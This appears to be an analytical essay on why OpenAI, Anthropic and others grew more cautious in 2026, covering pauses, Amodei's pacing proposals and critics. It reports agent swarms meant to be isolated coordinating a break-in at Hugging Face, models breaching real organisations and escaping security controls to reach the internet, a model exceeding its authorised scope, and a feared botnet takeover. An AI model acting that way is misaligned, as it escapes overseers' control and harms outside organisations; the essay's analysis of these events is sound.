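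Anthropic also loosened a commitment in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. PC Gamer quotes the policy's reasoning that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

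That argument is about competitors and doesn't depend on AI being weak. If anything, rising capability made the old promise harder to keep, because a pledge to pause becomes a serious constraint only when the conditions for pausing are close.

Attack of the Fanboy reports that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, denied that the company was giving in to market incentives. According to the same article, Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of about $380 billion, and its revenue was growing tenfold a year. GovAI, a research institute, concluded in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow in practice. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

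By June, Anthropic had proposed a way to slow or stop the whole industry if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In a passage quoted by the writer Robin Sloan, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also called for new laws that month. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares legislators to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

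These proposals came before the summer's break-ins became public, so embarrassment can't explain them. They also required very little of Anthropic, because they depended on other companies or Congress to act.

### Agents that reached outside systems

The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face was the first to disclose it, on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

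On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. So more than one company had this problem, and the public had no way of knowing about it for months at a time.

Developers still decide much of what to disclose. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's reporting duty depends on how regulators interpret one definition. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach in Australia. Any count of incidents before and after the summer therefore partly reflects how willing companies are to disclose them.

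In the July incidents, the way the agents went wrong made them seem powerful. This also complicates Sutskever's explanation, which was that mistakes made AI seem weak and that companies would worry once the mistakes faded.

### The pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

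Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). But in a post on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. Press accounts give two different causes, both involving actions by its agents. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, dates that escape to 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

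Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is probably the strongest evidence for Sutskever's prediction. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and it gave up sales because the model was hard to control, not because of any capability threshold.

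OpenAI kept building more capable Astra models after refusing to release an unsatisfactory one. By the end of November it had classed a model called GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Amodei's first essay on pacing

By then, several people in charge of building the models had started to call for a slowdown. On 6 September, Pachocki argued that no developer should keep scaling at maximum speed. Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the same day that its agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

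A week later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

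Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is close to LeCun's turbojet argument, except that Amodei thinks researchers no longer need to wait. In his view, today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

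He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed.

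### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Amodei (2026) added dates and draft rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. But Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It would delay further if Amodei wasn't satisfied with progress on security and alignment.

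The essay also proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI describes them alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, plus reports of serious incidents | Publishes regular Risk Reports |
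| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Works with METR and AISI |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's at every frontier company | Has begun to admit evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors | Waits 14 days |
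| Pacing | No training or deployment past set capability levels without matching gains in safety | Has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

The speed limit would give people time to study a new model before it helped design the next one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Safety research with the new model could start straight away. The same agency would set the capability levels for the last principle; Amodei gives no numbers for them. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale.

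In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) roughly calculates how much time the 14-day waits would add. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing the ability to stop its AI, and that nobody makes progress during the waits. Six waits would then add 84 days, less than three months.

By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. His legal proposal fits his goal fairly well if the calculation's assumptions hold. Anthropic's experiment falls far short of that goal, and Amodei acknowledges that it is only a first small step.

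The pretraining delay sets Anthropic back more. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. At the recent pace, capability on METR's measure of task length grows by about 30% in six weeks.

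Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale internal research continues during the delay, so the model Anthropic starts training in January may be better than the one it would have started in November. Outsiders can't tell when Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to begin, but an embedded evaluator could find out, which is a good reason to have one.

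### Staff, computing power and speed

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical people from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring. Constantin reports that more than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. This looks like the reverse of what happened at OpenAI in 2024. But Anthropic supplied the figures itself and didn't say how many people remain on capabilities, so it's unclear whether this is a major change of direction or a modest one.

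By its own account, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nobody can say how much safer this made the company without knowing how serious the issues were. A single flaw that let someone steal a model's weights, for example, would matter more than thousands of outdated software packages.

OpenAI's main figure for computing power is the 20% of extra computing that its new monitoring requires, measured against the work being monitored. The percentage varies with the type of work. If monitored work used a quarter of a company's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the company's total. The figure is easy to misunderstand, and Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that OpenAI isn't devoting 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

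This is also OpenAI's own estimate, but unlike the abandoned 20% pledge, the monitoring is built into certain training runs and tests, so a manager can't simply refuse it the way executives refused the earlier team's requests. OpenAI has also extended the requirement to any use of Astra, and monitoring will take more resources as more of its models become capable enough to need it.

METR made a rare outside measurement in November, after Anthropic let METR researchers examine internal data and interview staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic withheld much of the supporting evidence from the public for commercial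 reasons.

If a year's worth of progress now takes 26 weeks, as that estimate implies, the six-week delay stretches it to 32 weeks, which is still about 1.6 times as fast as the year before. Anthropic may well be giving safety a larger share of its effort while having less time for safety work on each gain in capability.

Anthropic delayed the general release of some new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. Delaying a launch costs revenue, so this is better evidence of changed priorities than an essay. The evidence is hard to weigh without knowing which models were involved and how long the delays lasted.

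### Google, Meta and the White House

Sutskever predicted that all AI companies would change, but Google didn't visibly slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google claims the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Constantin reports that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit it.

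Judging by what companies gave up, there is little sign that Google slowed down to be more cautious that autumn, even though it had some of the most capable models. Frequent releases don't necessarily mean a company is careless, and Google could be spending more on safety than before without announcing it.

Meta is a mixed case. In August, PYMNTS described it as speeding up, in contrast to OpenAI, and in September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A joint slowdown would be less necessary if individual companies reliably delayed unsafe models. But OpenAI also held back a model, and its managers still concluded that the industry needed common limits.

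Sutskever's expectation that governments would want to act is only partly right so far. In late September President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Under the Accord, each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

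Amodei credits the Accord with encouraging steps like his embedded evaluators. The Accord could have some influence, since a company that refused an auditor would have to explain itself in public. But an auditor under a voluntary agreement can't stop a release, and the Accord contains no request to slow down.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon as calls for restrictions grow.

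### Four explanations for the change

OpenAI and Anthropic became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Sutskever attributes this to more powerful AI frightening the people who build it, but there are at least three other explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability itself | Every leading company grows more careful as its models improve, with or without an incident | Anthropic's proposals in June and its delay in November | Anthropic's dropped pledge in February, Google's releases |
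| Embarrassment after incidents | Caution follows a public failure and concentrates on that failure | OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Anthropic's proposals in June |
| Legal exposure | Caution rises with new laws and lawsuits, and covers what the law covers | OpenAI's pause in the month the EU's enforcement powers began | Amodei's support for new rules and continued liability |
| Commercial advantage | Companies slow down when it costs them little or also slows rivals | Anthropic's conditional offers | OpenAI's shelved model |

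Incidents best explain the timing of OpenAI's actions. It paused within about a month of learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and again soon after the September escape. The changes it made, such as tighter sandboxes and wider monitoring, also match those failures. Capability still mattered, since early results suggesting that Astra might be Critical arrived in the same weeks. The incidents were also partly a result of capability, because a weaker swarm wouldn't have got into Hugging Face, and it may take alarming incidents for people to feel that AI is powerful.

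Anthropic's November delay is the clearest evidence that capability gains alone changed priorities. Amodei says it was not a response to any security incident or specific concern, but Anthropic had four incidents of its own that year, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic had recently announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which is the kind of change a capability-based policy should respond to.

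Legal exposure is hard to separate from other influences because the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, while OpenAI was dealing with the break-in and with GPT-6.1 Astra. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI. Fear of the law would explain careful record-keeping better than it explains shelving Astra, because no law clearly prohibited the model's release. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would also be unlikely to argue, as Amodei does, that following a new federal law shouldn't protect it from liability.

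Companies behave as if legal exposure were separate from safety. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as its real one. If other companies do the same, legal duties may change what they write in their frameworks more than how they make decisions.

Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for slowing down. It had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, ABC News reports. Shares move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay or that the delay was a marketing exercise, but it weakens the claim that the market would ruin any company that slowed down by six weeks.

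Amodei wants commercial advantage to be one reason companies adopt safety practices, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. If he is right, a commercial motive can make a company safer, but only in ways that job candidates and customers notice, and few of them would notice how well a company isolates an internal evaluation.

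These explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If embarrassment was the main cause, we would expect companies to relax after a few quiet months. If it was commercial advantage, we would expect Anthropic to start pretraining in January whether or not its security is ready, particularly if Google is ahead. If Anthropic delays longer without a new incident or a matching delay at other companies, that would be strong evidence that capability itself had changed its priorities.

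### Self-serving or inadequate

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would protect the companies that are already ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules for frontier companies would suit those that can afford large legal teams, and that these companies would write the rules and then shut out everyone else. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off.

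Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection. But a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the full requirements for testing, auditors and waiting periods just as it caught up. Scientific American made a milder version of this point in June, noting that Anthropic was calling for brakes in a race in which it was a front-runner.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better grounds for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues that the company has aimed for minimal oversight, despite what Amodei writes in his essays. TechCrunch recalled that a draft Anthropic bill, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further. Diario TI got both reports second-hand. The company may also have changed its mind, and its next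 draft bill should make its position clear.

Other critics think the proposals would do too little. Thezvi, who supports several of the principles, calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build superintelligence safely. He also reports that outside evaluators haven't received an employee's full access because companies want to protect trade secrets. The embedded evaluators were supposed to make the other promises checkable, so restricting their access weakens those promises too.

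A company's rules can be both self-serving and inadequate. A law that required extensive paperwork but set its capability thresholds too high would burden newcomers without slowing the leaders.

Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading the second essay. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticised Alexander's argument.

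Much of this dispute depends on how far ahead the leading company is. If Anthropic stopped with a three-month lead and nobody else changed their plans, a competitor would reach the same point about three months later. Stopping by itself would gain roughly as much time as the 84 days that Häggström finds so inadequate. Any larger benefit would have to come from raising awareness and so persuading other companies or governments to stop as well.
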